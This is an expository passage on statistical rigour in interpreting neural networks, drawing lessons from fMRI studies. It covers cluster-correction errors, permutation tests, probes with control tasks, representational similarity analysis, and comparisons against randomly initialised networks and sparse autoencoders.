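The parts also have to be independent. For fMRI, Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend separating whole scanning runs, because readings taken close together share noise. The equivalent for a language model is to keep related stimuli in the same part. If a study has ten versions of the story about Anna's keys, all ten and their matched controls belong in one part. Otherwise a unit that responds to incidental wording in that story will look reliable in both parts.

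Circularity can also return through choices that do not look like selection, such as picking the layer or pooling method that works best on the second half of the stimuli. An unbiased estimate then requires a third set.

### How imaging checked its own methods

Neuroscientists had long used cluster size to guard against false positives, but they had rarely tested this method on real scans. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested it on scans of 499 healthy people at rest. They ran 3 million group analyses, treating the scans as if these people had performed tasks at set times. Since nobody had performed a task, a method with a 5% error rate should have found activity in 5% of the analyses.

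Tests of single voxels met this standard and were often stricter than necessary, but tests of clusters failed to meet it. Their error rate depended on the initial threshold a voxel must pass to count towards a cluster. *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), an earlier version of the work, reported error rates of up to 60% with an initial threshold of p = 0.01. A threshold of p = 0.001 worked much better. The paper also tested the informal rule of combining p < 0.001 with a minimum of ten voxels, and most of the software found false activity in 50 to 90% of the analyses.

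The statistical formulas assume that the similarity between voxels follows a bell curve as distance increases. In real scans, it falls off more slowly, so noise forms larger clusters than the formulas predict. Flandin and Friston replied in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* that cluster tests fail only when the initial threshold is low, and that this weakness was already well known.

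News reports exaggerated the consequences, partly because *Cluster failure* had implied that the problem affected all 40,000 published fMRI studies. In NISOx's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols corrected the wording and estimated that about 3,500 papers had used the worst setting and about 13,000 had made no correction for multiple comparisons.

Even valid tests leave many decisions to the analyst. Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making decisions about gains and losses. Each team used its normal methods to test nine hypotheses about activity in particular brain regions, and no two teams chose the same steps. 84% of the teams reported a significant result for one hypothesis, 6% for three others, and between 21% and 37% for the remaining five.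 On average, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority, compared with 50% for an even split.

The teams' maps were more alike than their conclusions. Most of the unthresholded maps for a given hypothesis correlated strongly with one another, and combining them produced consistent evidence of activity for eight of the nine hypotheses. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues therefore recommend publishing unthresholded maps and running several analyses of the same data. For two hypotheses, however, seven teams produced maps that showed the opposite pattern to the rest. In four of these cases, the cause was a flawed model that did not separate the effect of gains from general activity during the task.

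### Where chance enters a network study

The lessons about clusters do not apply to a network, where the order of units is arbitrary and the only source of chance is the sample of stimuli. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that any method for interpreting a network therefore produces an estimate from limited data, which should be reported with its uncertainty.

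Counting tokens instead of stimuli as observations can make weak evidence look strong. If a unit has nearly the same activation at all twelve tokens of each sentence, treating the tokens as separate observations multiplies its t-value by √12, or about 3.5. A t-value of 1.5 becomes 5.2, which is enough to pass the Bonferroni threshold with 240 sentences per condition.

A researcher can sometimes avoid sampling error entirely by testing a model on every possible input. For example, there are only 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another. After running all of them, the researcher can treat the difference between hard and easy sums as a fact about that model on those inputs, without a significance test. Researchers can't test every sentence or story, and even a complete set of sums doesn't show how another model would behave. For a claim about language models in general, the models are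 the sample, as participants are in a brain study.

When the stimuli are a sample, a permutation test suits networks as well as brains. This method held up best in the tests by Eklund and colleagues, and it makes no assumption about how units relate to one another. With 240 sentences and 240 non-word strings, the researcher shuffles the labels, recalculates every unit's t-value, and records the largest in the whole model. After 1,000 shuffles, a threshold that only 50 of these maximums exceed has a family-wise error rate of about 5%. Each shuffle preserves the correlations between units, so the threshold is not needlessly strict. For matched pairs, the researcher randomly swaps the two labels within each pair. The model has to process each stimulus only once.

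A permutation test cannot detect a confound. In *Cluster failure revisited* (2018), Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols investigated why one version of the test still found too much activity in resting brains. In the worst dataset, they traced much of the problem to signals from a large vein, which appeared in the same place in many people. The error rate fell to the expected 5% only after they trained a program to remove such artefacts. A difference in length or punctuation between two sets of prompts would also pass the test. Méloux and colleagues also propose comparing results with those from a network with random weights, although they consider this a very low bar.

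The lesson from the 70 teams may matter more for networks than for brains. A researcher who chooses among three ways of combining tokens, three places to record, signed values or magnitudes, and three cut-off percentages has 54 possible analyses of the same prompts. Running them all would take considerable work with fMRI, but most of the network analyses need only arithmetic on saved activations, so a study can report how many of the 54 support its conclusion.

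## Reading patterns spread over many units

A test of single units, however carefully corrected, can miss a difference that appears only when units are combined. Suppose a researcher records two units for three stimuli in each condition (invented activations):

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 − unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition A | 1, 5, 9 | 0, 4, 8 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Condition B | 0, 4, 8 | 1, 5, 9 | −1, −1, −1 |

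Unit 1 averages 5 in condition A and 4 in condition B, but its variance within each condition is 16, so

$$t = \frac{5 - 4}{\sqrt{16/3 + 16/3}} \approx 0.31$$

For unit 2, t is about −0.31. Neither unit would pass even an uncorrected threshold, but the difference between them separates the conditions perfectly. Both units vary mostly with something else, perhaps the length of the text, and subtracting one from the other cancels this shared variation.

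A unit can help distinguish the conditions without responding to the condition itself. If unit 2's activations were 0, 4 and 8 in both conditions, its t-value would be zero. Subtracting its activations from unit 1's would still leave 1 for every stimulus in condition A and 0 for every stimulus in condition B. A unit's weight in a successful combination therefore does not show that the unit responds to the condition.

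### Decoding objects from brain scans

Neuroscientists call methods that use many voxels together multivariate pattern analysis, or decoding. An early example is *Distributed and overlapping representations of faces and objects in ventral temporal cortex* (Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues, 2001). Haxby's group proposed that every kind of object produces its own pattern across a wide stretch of cortex, in which weak responses matter as well as strong ones. Some researchers at the time thought instead that the lower temporal lobe contained a few areas specialised for particular kinds of object, such as faces.

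In one fMRI study, six people looked at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and scrambled images. The researchers split each person's scanning runs into odd and even ones and computed the activity pattern for each category in each half. To test whether chairs and shoes produced different patterns, for example, they correlated the chair pattern from the even runs with the chair and shoe patterns from the odd runs. They counted the comparison as correct if the two chair patterns correlated more strongly. This method was correct in 96% of comparisons, while guessing would be correct in 50%.

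The group then left out every voxel that responded most strongly to either of the two categories in a comparison, and accuracy fell only to 94%. They also tested only the small region that responded most strongly to faces. The patterns there still identified categories with 83% accuracy, and accuracy was above chance for every category except shoes. A localizer that keeps only the most responsive voxels would discard much of this information, and calling an area a "face region" would obscure what its patterns reveal about other categories.

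Cowell and Cottrell, in *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*, trained an artificial network on six categories of photographs and applied pattern analysis to its activations. The results agreed with those of Haxby and colleagues, and also with those of a second fMRI study that had contradicted Haxby's findings. If one network can produce both sets of results, neither set alone can show which account of how the cortex is organised is right.

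### Training a probe

The equivalent tool for a neural network is the probe. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_d x_d + b$$

A positive score means condition A and a negative score means condition B. In the two-unit example, weights of 1 and −1 with $b = 0$ classify every stimulus correctly. In practice, a program finds the weights by adjusting them to reduce errors on labelled stimuli. The weights define a direction in the space of activations.

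With 4,096 units and 480 stimuli, the probe has far more weights than stimuli, so it can fit almost any set of labels perfectly, including random ones. The researcher therefore has to measure the probe's accuracy on held-out stimuli, usually by cross-validation.

### Control tasks

High accuracy on held-out data shows that a probe can work out the label from the activations, but the probe may have learned to derive the label from other information in them. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to name the part of speech of each word in a text. Many English words nearly always have the same part of speech. If the activations only identify the word, the probe can memorise each word's usual part of speech and do well on new sentences, which consist mostly of the same words.

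Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily a probe can do this. They randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags they used for parts of speech, so "cat" might have tag 10 in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each word's tag. They subtracted the probe's accuracy on this control task from its accuracy on the real task and called the difference the probe's selectivity, which is unrelated to the selectivity of a unit.

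They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model that is not a transformer. Some probes had a hidden layer between the activations and the answer, which let them learn more complicated rules. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

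The large hidden layer raised accuracy on parts of speech by only 0.1 points but made the probe much better at memorising. Control tasks can also change which layer of a model looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's advantage may arise only because words are easier to identify there.

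Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. That inference fails if the real labels correlate with a confound such as length, because a probe can use length to predict the real labels but not the random ones.

A better control keeps the suspected confound and removes everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested probes that predict whether activations from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. For its controls, the study shuffled the success labels only among activations from the same position, which preserved the link between position and success.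 The score was the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in LLaMA-3.1-8B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5-7B.

Shuffling labels freely between inputs is a weaker check. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled whole sequences of labels this way, and the control probes stayed within a quarter of a percentage point of chance accuracy. But shuffling leaves no rule that carries over to new inputs, so even a probe that could memorise a huge amount would score no better. This control can detect test data that has leaked into training, but not a probe that is too powerful.

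The random-tag control is itself weak because it assumes that success with random tags must come from the probe, but activations that identify a word also determine its tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) encountered this problem with a method that reads out a property by prompting the model instead of training a separate classifier. The method reached 74% accuracy on random tags, only 20 points below its accuracy on parts of speech. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, although the other experiments suggested the opposite.

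*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed replacing accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The count includes the bits used to describe or learn the probe's rule, so a long memorised list takes more bits than a simple rule, even if both give the same accuracy. According to the paper, researchers do not have to tune the probe's size for this measure, as they do for selectivity.

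### Information that is present but not used

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information is present, not that the network uses it. In the two-unit example, the sum of the two activations might track the length of the text, and a probe could easily read the length from it. But if the next layer uses only the difference between the activations, adding the same amount to both changes the sum but not the output.

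Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, criticised neuroscientists for overlooking this distinction. They used the term "decoder's dictum" for the principle that being able to decode something from brain activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. They argued that the dictum is false because researchers rarely know what information the decoder uses.

The main example is the primary visual cortex, where cells that respond most strongly to lines of the same orientation lie together in narrow columns. A typical voxel is wider than a column, so it should average out these differences between columns, but decoders can still identify the tilt of a set of stripes. They might use a slight imbalance between the columns in each voxel, a bias that varies across the map of the visual field, or responses to the edges of the striped patch. Only the first directly involves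 the columns' different responses to orientation.

Decoding accuracy can even point to the wrong area. Decoders read the direction of motion more accurately from the primary visual cortex than from area MT, although most cells in MT encode direction and fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex are sensitive to motion.

Network recordings also contain information that the network does not use. A model first represents a word as a list of numbers, and the residual stream can carry the information in that list forward, so a probe may still find it many layers later. According to Méloux and colleagues, Ravichander and colleagues (2021) showed that probes can extract features that a network inherits from its input but does not use. In one experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, a probe read a simple property of the input with at least 98% accuracy even though the network was untrained.

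Elazar and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model uses information about a property by removing that information and checking whether the model's behaviour changes, a method called amnesic probing. Removing one probe's direction may not be enough, because a network can hold the same information in several directions. A second probe, trained after the removal, can detect information that remains.

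### Comparing networks by distances

Probes test one property at a time. Comparing everything represented in two networks, or in a network and a brain, is difficult because the units of one have no known counterparts in the other. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) addresses this problem by comparing the distances between activation patterns within each system instead of the patterns themselves.

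Suppose a network with two units has activations of (0, 0) for "dog", (0, 3) for "cat" and (4, 0) for "hammer". The researcher first computes the distance between each pair of patterns. For "cat" and "hammer", it is

$$\sqrt{(0-4)^2 + (3-0)^2} = 5$$

The distances form a matrix:

| | Dog | Cat | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Cat | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Hammer | 4 | 5 | 0 |

A second network has three units, with activations of (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 7) and (9, 1, 1) for the same words. The distances between these patterns are 6, 8 and 10. The researcher then correlates the distances on one side of the diagonal, matching the first network's 3, 4 and 5 with the second's 6, 8 and 10. The correlation is 1, even though the networks have different numbers of units. A network with distances of 5, 4 and 3 would have a correlation of −1 with both.

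A study with 100 stimuli has 4,950 pairwise distances, which are not independent because each stimulus contributes to 99 of them. A permutation test should therefore shuffle the stimulus labels in one matrix, not the individual distances.

The method ignores any rotation of the activations, so the choice of axes doesn't matter. It also ignores a constant added to every pattern. If the researcher compares matrices by correlation, it ignores overall scale too. But it doesn't show which units or directions separate the stimuli, or why. The patterns for "dog" and "cat" might be close because both are animals or because both words have three letters.

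### Features that take up little of the variance

The distance between two activation patterns depends mostly on whatever changes the activations most, which may not be what matters most to the network's computation. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this with networks whose tasks they had designed. In the simplest experiment, a small feed-forward network received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and was trained to output two features. The easy feature was the value of one input. The hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. After training, the network computed both features perfectly on new inputs.

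The researchers then predicted the activations in the last hidden layer from each feature and calculated how much of the variation it explained:

$$\text{share} = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error of the prediction}}{\text{total variance of the activations}}$$

The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%, although the network's output depended equally on both. Most units responded to the easy feature. Even units that carried information about the hard feature tended to respond more to the easy one, so a researcher who labelled units by their strongest response would overlook the hard one.

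The imbalance distorts principal component analysis, a common way to simplify activations. This method finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Researchers often plot only the first two of these components. In this network, such a plot showed two clean clusters, separated by the easy feature, and almost nothing of the hard one. When the researchers kept only two components, the network's output was still perfectly accurate for the easy feature. For the hard feature, its accuracy was no better than chance with fewer than four components.

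To see the effect on similarity analysis, suppose that changing the easy feature moves the activations ten times as far, in squared distance, as changing the hard one, and that the two movements are perpendicular. Suppose also that nothing else varies and that the four kinds of pair in the table are equally common.

| The two stimuli differ in | Network that computes both | Easy feature only | Hard feature only |
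|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The hard feature | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The easy feature | 3.16 | 1 | 0 |
| Both features | 3.32 | 1 | 1 |

The distances in the network that computes both features correlate at 0.97 with those in the easy-only network and at 0.20 with those in the hard-only network. A researcher who knew only these two correlations would conclude that the first network barely computes the hard feature.

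Lampinen and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. Some networks that computed only hard features even looked more similar to networks that computed easy ones than to other networks with the same task. A network can work out whether exactly one of two inputs is on in several ways. For example, it can check for "either but not both", or check separately for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". These methods give the same answer but produce different activations.

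The order of learning also contributes to the gap, since networks normally learn the easy feature first. When the researchers trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close. It closed only when they also counted the variance explained by every possible pattern of the four relevant inputs, which covers all the ways to reach the answer. Features also took up less variance when they were rare in the training data or when a transformer had to report them later in its output.

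The easier feature did not always dominate. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although they learned colour more easily. One combination of training settings in the small networks slightly favoured the hard feature. All these networks were much smaller than current language models and learned artificial tasks, so the 50% and 5% figures are weak evidence of how large the effect is in a language model.

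The network used the information it held about the hard feature. The researchers computed the difference between the average activations with and without each feature, then added or subtracted it. This reversed the network's answers about that feature without affecting its answers about the other, except when the change to the hard feature was very large. The hard feature needed a smaller change, as one would expect from its smaller share of the variance.

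One objection is that the imbalance is not a bias, because easy and hard features require different computations. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) accept that this may be true, but answer that the researcher's conclusions are still biased. They also accept that similarity analysis detects something real, since a network that computes both features shares a computation with one that computes only the easy feature. But it is a mistake to treat high similarity as evidence that the rest of the computation matches.

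Changing the distance measure does not easily solve the problem. Measuring the angle between patterns gave similar results. Giving every direction equal weight would be worse, because the small network's two outputs depend on at most two directions in the last hidden layer, and the other directions would add only noise. Sparse autoencoders may have the same weakness as principal components, because their training penalises errors in large features more than in small ones.

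A linear probe trained on the hard feature would find it, since the network computes its answer linearly from the last hidden layer. But the researcher must already suspect that the feature exists. Interventions have a similar limit when researchers target only the strongest components, because they can confirm that those components matter but don't show which others do.

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show how little activations can, in principle, reveal about a computation. This kind of encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Every intermediate result looks meaningless to anyone without the key, but the decrypted answer is correct. The method is too slow for many practical uses, and the need for efficient computation may push trained networks towards more readable activations.

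They recommend first listing everything a system can do and then checking whether the known features account for all of it. For the small network, that list has two entries, and a researcher would soon notice that the largest components explain only one of them. A language model has too many abilities for anyone to list.

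## Comparing with networks that have learned nothing

Bennett and colleagues knew that the dead salmon they scanned was not judging anyone's feelings, so they could tell that any apparent sign of it in the scan was false. Researchers can be similarly certain that a neural network with random weights has learned nothing. If an analysis finds sentiment units in such a network, finding them in a trained network does not show that training produced them.

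An untrained network is a stricter test than the dead salmon, because the salmon did not respond to the photographs at all, whereas a random network still computes different activations for different inputs. Méloux and colleagues ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a copy of BERT with random weights and averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens. Some principal components correlated with the reviewer's opinion at p < 0.05, although the researchers expect these correlations to disappear after correction for multiple comparisons. A probe trained on the activations also did better than chance on held-out sentences, because the activations still carry information about the words in each sentence.

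A random network starts from an arbitrary list of numbers for each word, but the list is the same whenever that word occurs. Suppose the lists are (0.3, −1.2) for "great", (−0.8, 0.5) for "awful" and (1.1, 0.4) for "film". The average for "great film" is then (0.7, −0.4), and the average for "awful film" is (0.15, 0.45). The second unit is negative for praise and positive for criticism, so a probe can classify both phrases correctly. With 768 units, a probe can do the same for many words. The probe classifies the sentiment using activations that only carry information about which words were in the sentence.

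### Which null model to use

Méloux and colleagues list several null models, including random weights, and each removes something different. One keeps the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that first represent each token) and randomises the blocks that follow.

| Null model | What remains | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | The network's design and the input text | Did training produce the result? |
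| Trained embeddings, random blocks | What the model learned about single tokens | Does the result depend on more than the embeddings? |
| Partly trained model | What the model learned early in training | When did the result appear? |
| Randomly rotated activations | The same information along different axes | Are the model's own units special? |
| Shuffled labels | The trained model and all its activations | Could the result come from a chance sample of stimuli? |

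The wrong comparison can make a test useless. If a researcher shuffled the labels of the film reviews, a probe would score about 50%. The probe on the random version of BERT would easily beat that, so a comparison with shuffled labels can't show whether the result needed training. A random rotation, which Bau and colleagues used to test single units, can't test a linear probe, because the probe's weights can be rotated to match with no loss of accuracy.

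None of these null models requires training a language model from scratch, and rotating saved activations does not require running the model again.

### Calculating a p-value from random networks

A researcher analyses the trained network, repeats the whole analysis on $B$ random networks, and counts how many of them do at least as well:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null results at least as large}}{B + 1}$$

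If the trained network were no different from the random ones, its result would be equally likely to take any rank among all $B + 1$ networks. The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network. If a probe reaches 82% accuracy on the trained network and at least 82% on 3 of 100 random networks, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. The result can be any measure the researcher can calculate for both kinds of network. For a localizer, it could be the average difference in activation between sentences and non-words in the top 1% of units, measured on new stimuli.

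The number of random networks limits how small p can be. With 20, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the 0.05 threshold for a single test. But BERT has 12 layers, and a Bonferroni correction for testing all of them lowers the threshold to 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. Meeting that threshold requires at least 239 random networks, which allow a p-value as low as 1/240. Méloux and colleagues used 20 in the first version of their paper and 100 in a later one. Even with 100, p can't fall below about 0.0099, so no layer could meet the Bonferroni threshold, even if it beat every random network by a wide margin.

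The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs fewer random networks if several layers of the trained network score higher than their random counterparts. When three of the 12 layers beat all 100 random networks, the p-value limit at rank three is 0.05 × 3/12 = 0.0125, and all three pass. With only 20 random networks, all 12 layers would have to beat all of them. Another option is to put the layers on a common scale, take the best layer score from each network, and compare those scores in a single test. This tests whether the trained network scores unusually high in any layer, and 20 random networks can be enough.

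### What remained of three probing results

Méloux and colleagues applied the test to a trained BERT model. They trained a probe at each layer to classify the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from film reviews, and did the same for 100 random versions of the model. The probe on the trained model clearly beat guessing at every layer. However, the group could not distinguish its accuracy from that of the random networks at any layer, although the gap widened towards the later layers.

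They then tested parts of speech, using 500 sentences and one activation pattern per token. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, as in earlier studies, and only these layers remained significantly better than the random networks. Since some layers passed, the group cannot have required the Bonferroni threshold for 12 layers, which no layer could have met with only 100 random networks. Their failure to find a difference for sentiment is therefore not just a result of using 100 networks.

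The other layers of BERT may still contain information about parts of speech. A random network preserves enough information to identify many words, so a probe can memorise their tags, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task. This raises the baseline score against which the trained network is compared.

The third test repeated an experiment by Gurnee and Tegmark, who had trained probes to predict the locations of places from a language model's activations. Méloux and colleagues compared Pythia-160M, a small open model, with versions that kept its trained embeddings but had random blocks. R², the share of the variation in location that a probe explains, was about 0.45 for the embeddings alone and fell to about 0.38 after the last random block. Much of the apparent map of the world was therefore already in the embeddings, before the model had combined information from different tokens.

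The trained blocks improved the predictions slightly, and by the final layers the result was about 25 standard deviations above the random baseline. A slight improvement can produce such a large figure because the standard deviation measures the variation among random networks, which can be very small when they all preserve the same embeddings in much the same way. A study should also report the difference in R², which shows how much better the trained model's predictions are.

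### Faces and numbers in untrained vision networks

Some vision researchers have studied untrained networks because they expected to find something in them. Neuroscientists disagree about whether the face-selective neurons found in young monkeys require visual experience. Song, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, tested a version of AlexNet with randomly permuted weights, which keeps the weights' values but destroys their arrangement. They showed it faces and 15 other classes of image, and found units in the last convolutional layer that responded selectively to faces.

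In a fuller study, *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) report that face-selective units appear reliably in random networks, share many properties with face-selective neurons in monkeys, and allow an untrained network to detect faces. A random network has no output that means "face", so someone still has to train a classifier to read the answer from its units.

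They conclude that face selectivity can arise without experience, so a face-selective unit in a trained network may not be a result of training. Each unit responds most strongly to one of the 16 classes, and about 6% of units would prefer faces if preferences were evenly spread. Faces also resemble one another in shape and layout more than pieces of furniture do, so a random filter that responds strongly to one face will often respond strongly to others.

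Research on number has followed a similar course. Researchers first reported that a network trained only to recognise objects contained units that respond most strongly to a particular number of dots. Kim and colleagues (2021) then found such units in an untrained network. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes*, a later study, interprets the units in the untrained network as a sign of an innate mechanism that depends on the network's structure.

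According to *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, both groups showed that number-selective units could arise from a weighted sum of units whose activity rises with the number of dots and units whose activity falls. The invented activations below show how this works.

| Number of dots | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising unit | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Falling unit | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
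| Sum | 6 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 6 |

The sum of the two units' responses is highest for four dots, although neither unit responds most strongly to four. More dots usually mean more edges in the image, so random filters easily produce responses that rise or fall with the number of dots, and some random combinations of these responses will peak at a number in between.

*On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) disputes that the number units exist. The original study of the object-recognition network used only seven images for each combination of a number and a type of dot pattern. With 20 images, the share of units that qualified fell to about 2%, and with more images it reached zero. The paper also shows that the same analysis can find number units in a random network when given few enough images.

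False positives from a fixed threshold would not normally become rarer with more data, so the definition of a number unit probably explains why fewer units qualify when more images are used. A number unit must show a significant effect of number and no significant effect of the type of pattern. With seven images, the test can miss a small effect of pattern and so include a unit that more images would rule out. The result shows that few or none of these units respond to number alone, though they may still carry information about number.

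Trained and untrained networks also differ in how their number units respond, which a count of those units would not show. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* examined one network before and after training on objects. Before training, most of its number units preferred very small or very large numbers, as would happen if their responses simply rose or fell as dots were added. After training, more units preferred numbers in the middle of the range, as neurons in real brains do, and their responses were less variable.

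### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder can produce tens of thousands of features, too many for people to inspect, so researchers often use automatic scores to judge them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether these scores depend on what the language model has learned. For Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, they trained autoencoders on the residual stream of each trained model and of several random versions of it.

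One version of each model had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. A second kept the trained embeddings and randomised everything else. A third used the model's actual weights from before training. A further control ran the trained model but gave it a new random list of numbers for every token, so even the same word had a different input each time.

A language model with 70 billion weights read texts that activated a feature and wrote an explanation of the feature. It then read texts with certain tokens marked and judged from the explanation whether the feature was active on those tokens. The feature's score measured how accurate these judgments were. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control with inconsistent tokens scored close to chance. The random versions of the smallest models scored lower, which widened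 the gap between trained and random. An earlier study of one-layer transformers had also found that such scores distinguished trained networks from random ones.

The features differed more than their scores did. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread across different tokens. A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features there represent something more general than single words. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not rise this way. A feature that responds only to "because" is easy to explain and can score very well, even though the network has done little more than copy its input.

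A short calculation shows why random networks can have readable features. Suppose the activations are a mixture of a few features, so that $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions and $z$ says how strongly each feature is present. Multiplying by a random weight matrix gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions change from $D$ to $WD$, but $z$ is the same, so a sparse mixture stays sparse. Feed-forward blocks also apply a nonlinearity, which this calculation leaves out. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues found that random feed-forward networks could even make their inputs look sparser. They do not claim to know how much of the structure in random transformers comes from the text and how much from the network's design.

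The result may also be particular to language, where a rare word often corresponds to a distinct concept. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess-playing models, where autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. In chess, a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, depends on the arrangement of several pieces and has no token of its own.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, took a different approach. They kept the language model trained and randomised part of the autoencoder. In one baseline, they fixed its feature directions at random values. In another, they fixed the weights that determine when each feature becomes active. A third baseline started with random directions but allowed training to adjust them slightly. On activations from Gemma-2-2B and another model, these baselines came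 close to fully trained autoencoders:

| Measure | Baselines | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

But directions that can change only "slightly" can still learn a lot. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 units per layer, and even the closest of the autoencoder's 73,728 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.09 with a given concept. Training could raise this above 0.6 within the 0.8 limit. This baseline's success therefore doesn't show that random directions work as well as learned ones. The baselines with fully fixed weights test this more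 cleanly.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and nearly all the features they recovered were among the most common. The fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations quite accurately from features that the network does not use, which makes the good scores in the table less reassuring.

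### What a match with a random network means

Heap and colleagues stress that their results do not show that autoencoders fail to find learned features in trained models. Random networks pass on real information from their input, and a trained network may need the same information. Equal probe scores on the two networks mean only that the test has not detected an effect of training. If both probes score 80% on sentiment, for example, the trained network might still combine the words into a judgement it uses later, while the probe on the random network has to add up the words itself.

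Pairs of sentences that contain the same words in a different order can make the test more sensitive. For example, the embeddings of "It was good, not bad" and "It was bad, not good" have the same average, and a probe that relies on counting words cannot distinguish the two sentences. If a probe on the trained model can classify many such pairs and a probe on the random networks cannot, that is evidence that training taught the model to combine words.

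If a trained network outperforms the random ones, that is evidence that training changed its activations in a relevant way, but not that the network uses the property. Training also makes a network sensitive to word frequency, grammar and style. If the positive reviews in a sample are better written than the negative ones, a trained network could outperform every random one on "sentiment" by representing the quality of the prose.

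The result can also depend on how the researcher makes the random network. In Heap and colleagues' study, networks with newly drawn random weights resembled the trained model more closely than the same model did before training, probably because the new weights matched the trained ones in scale. Reporting only the comparison with the model before training would make the trained model look more distinctive. Reporting comparisons with several kinds of random network avoids this.

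### When several explanations fit

Méloux and colleagues argue that comparison with random networks does not solve a deeper problem they call non-identifiability, in which the recordings fit several explanations that contradict one another.

Probes that weight different units can fit the same recordings equally well. Suppose unit 1 minus unit 2 separates two conditions perfectly, and unit 3 always has the same activation as unit 1. A probe with weights (1, −1, 0) then gives every stimulus the same score as one with weights (0, −1, 1). Recording more stimuli will not settle whether unit 1 or unit 3 matters. Preferring small weights gives a unique solution, (0.5, −1, 0.5), but that solution depends on the researcher's preference and does not show which unit the network uses.

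Interventions can leave a similar ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues describe a network whose input is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. If a researcher sets only B to 0, the output is still correct for both inputs, so A seems to be the whole mechanism. Setting only A to 0 makes B seem to be the whole mechanism. Choosing the simplest explanation does not help, because the two explanations are equally simple.

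A different intervention resolves the ambiguity. With an input of 0, the researcher sets A to 1, and the output becomes 1. If B were the whole mechanism, the output would have stayed at 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out A as the whole mechanism. That leaves only the correct explanation, that either unit is sufficient.

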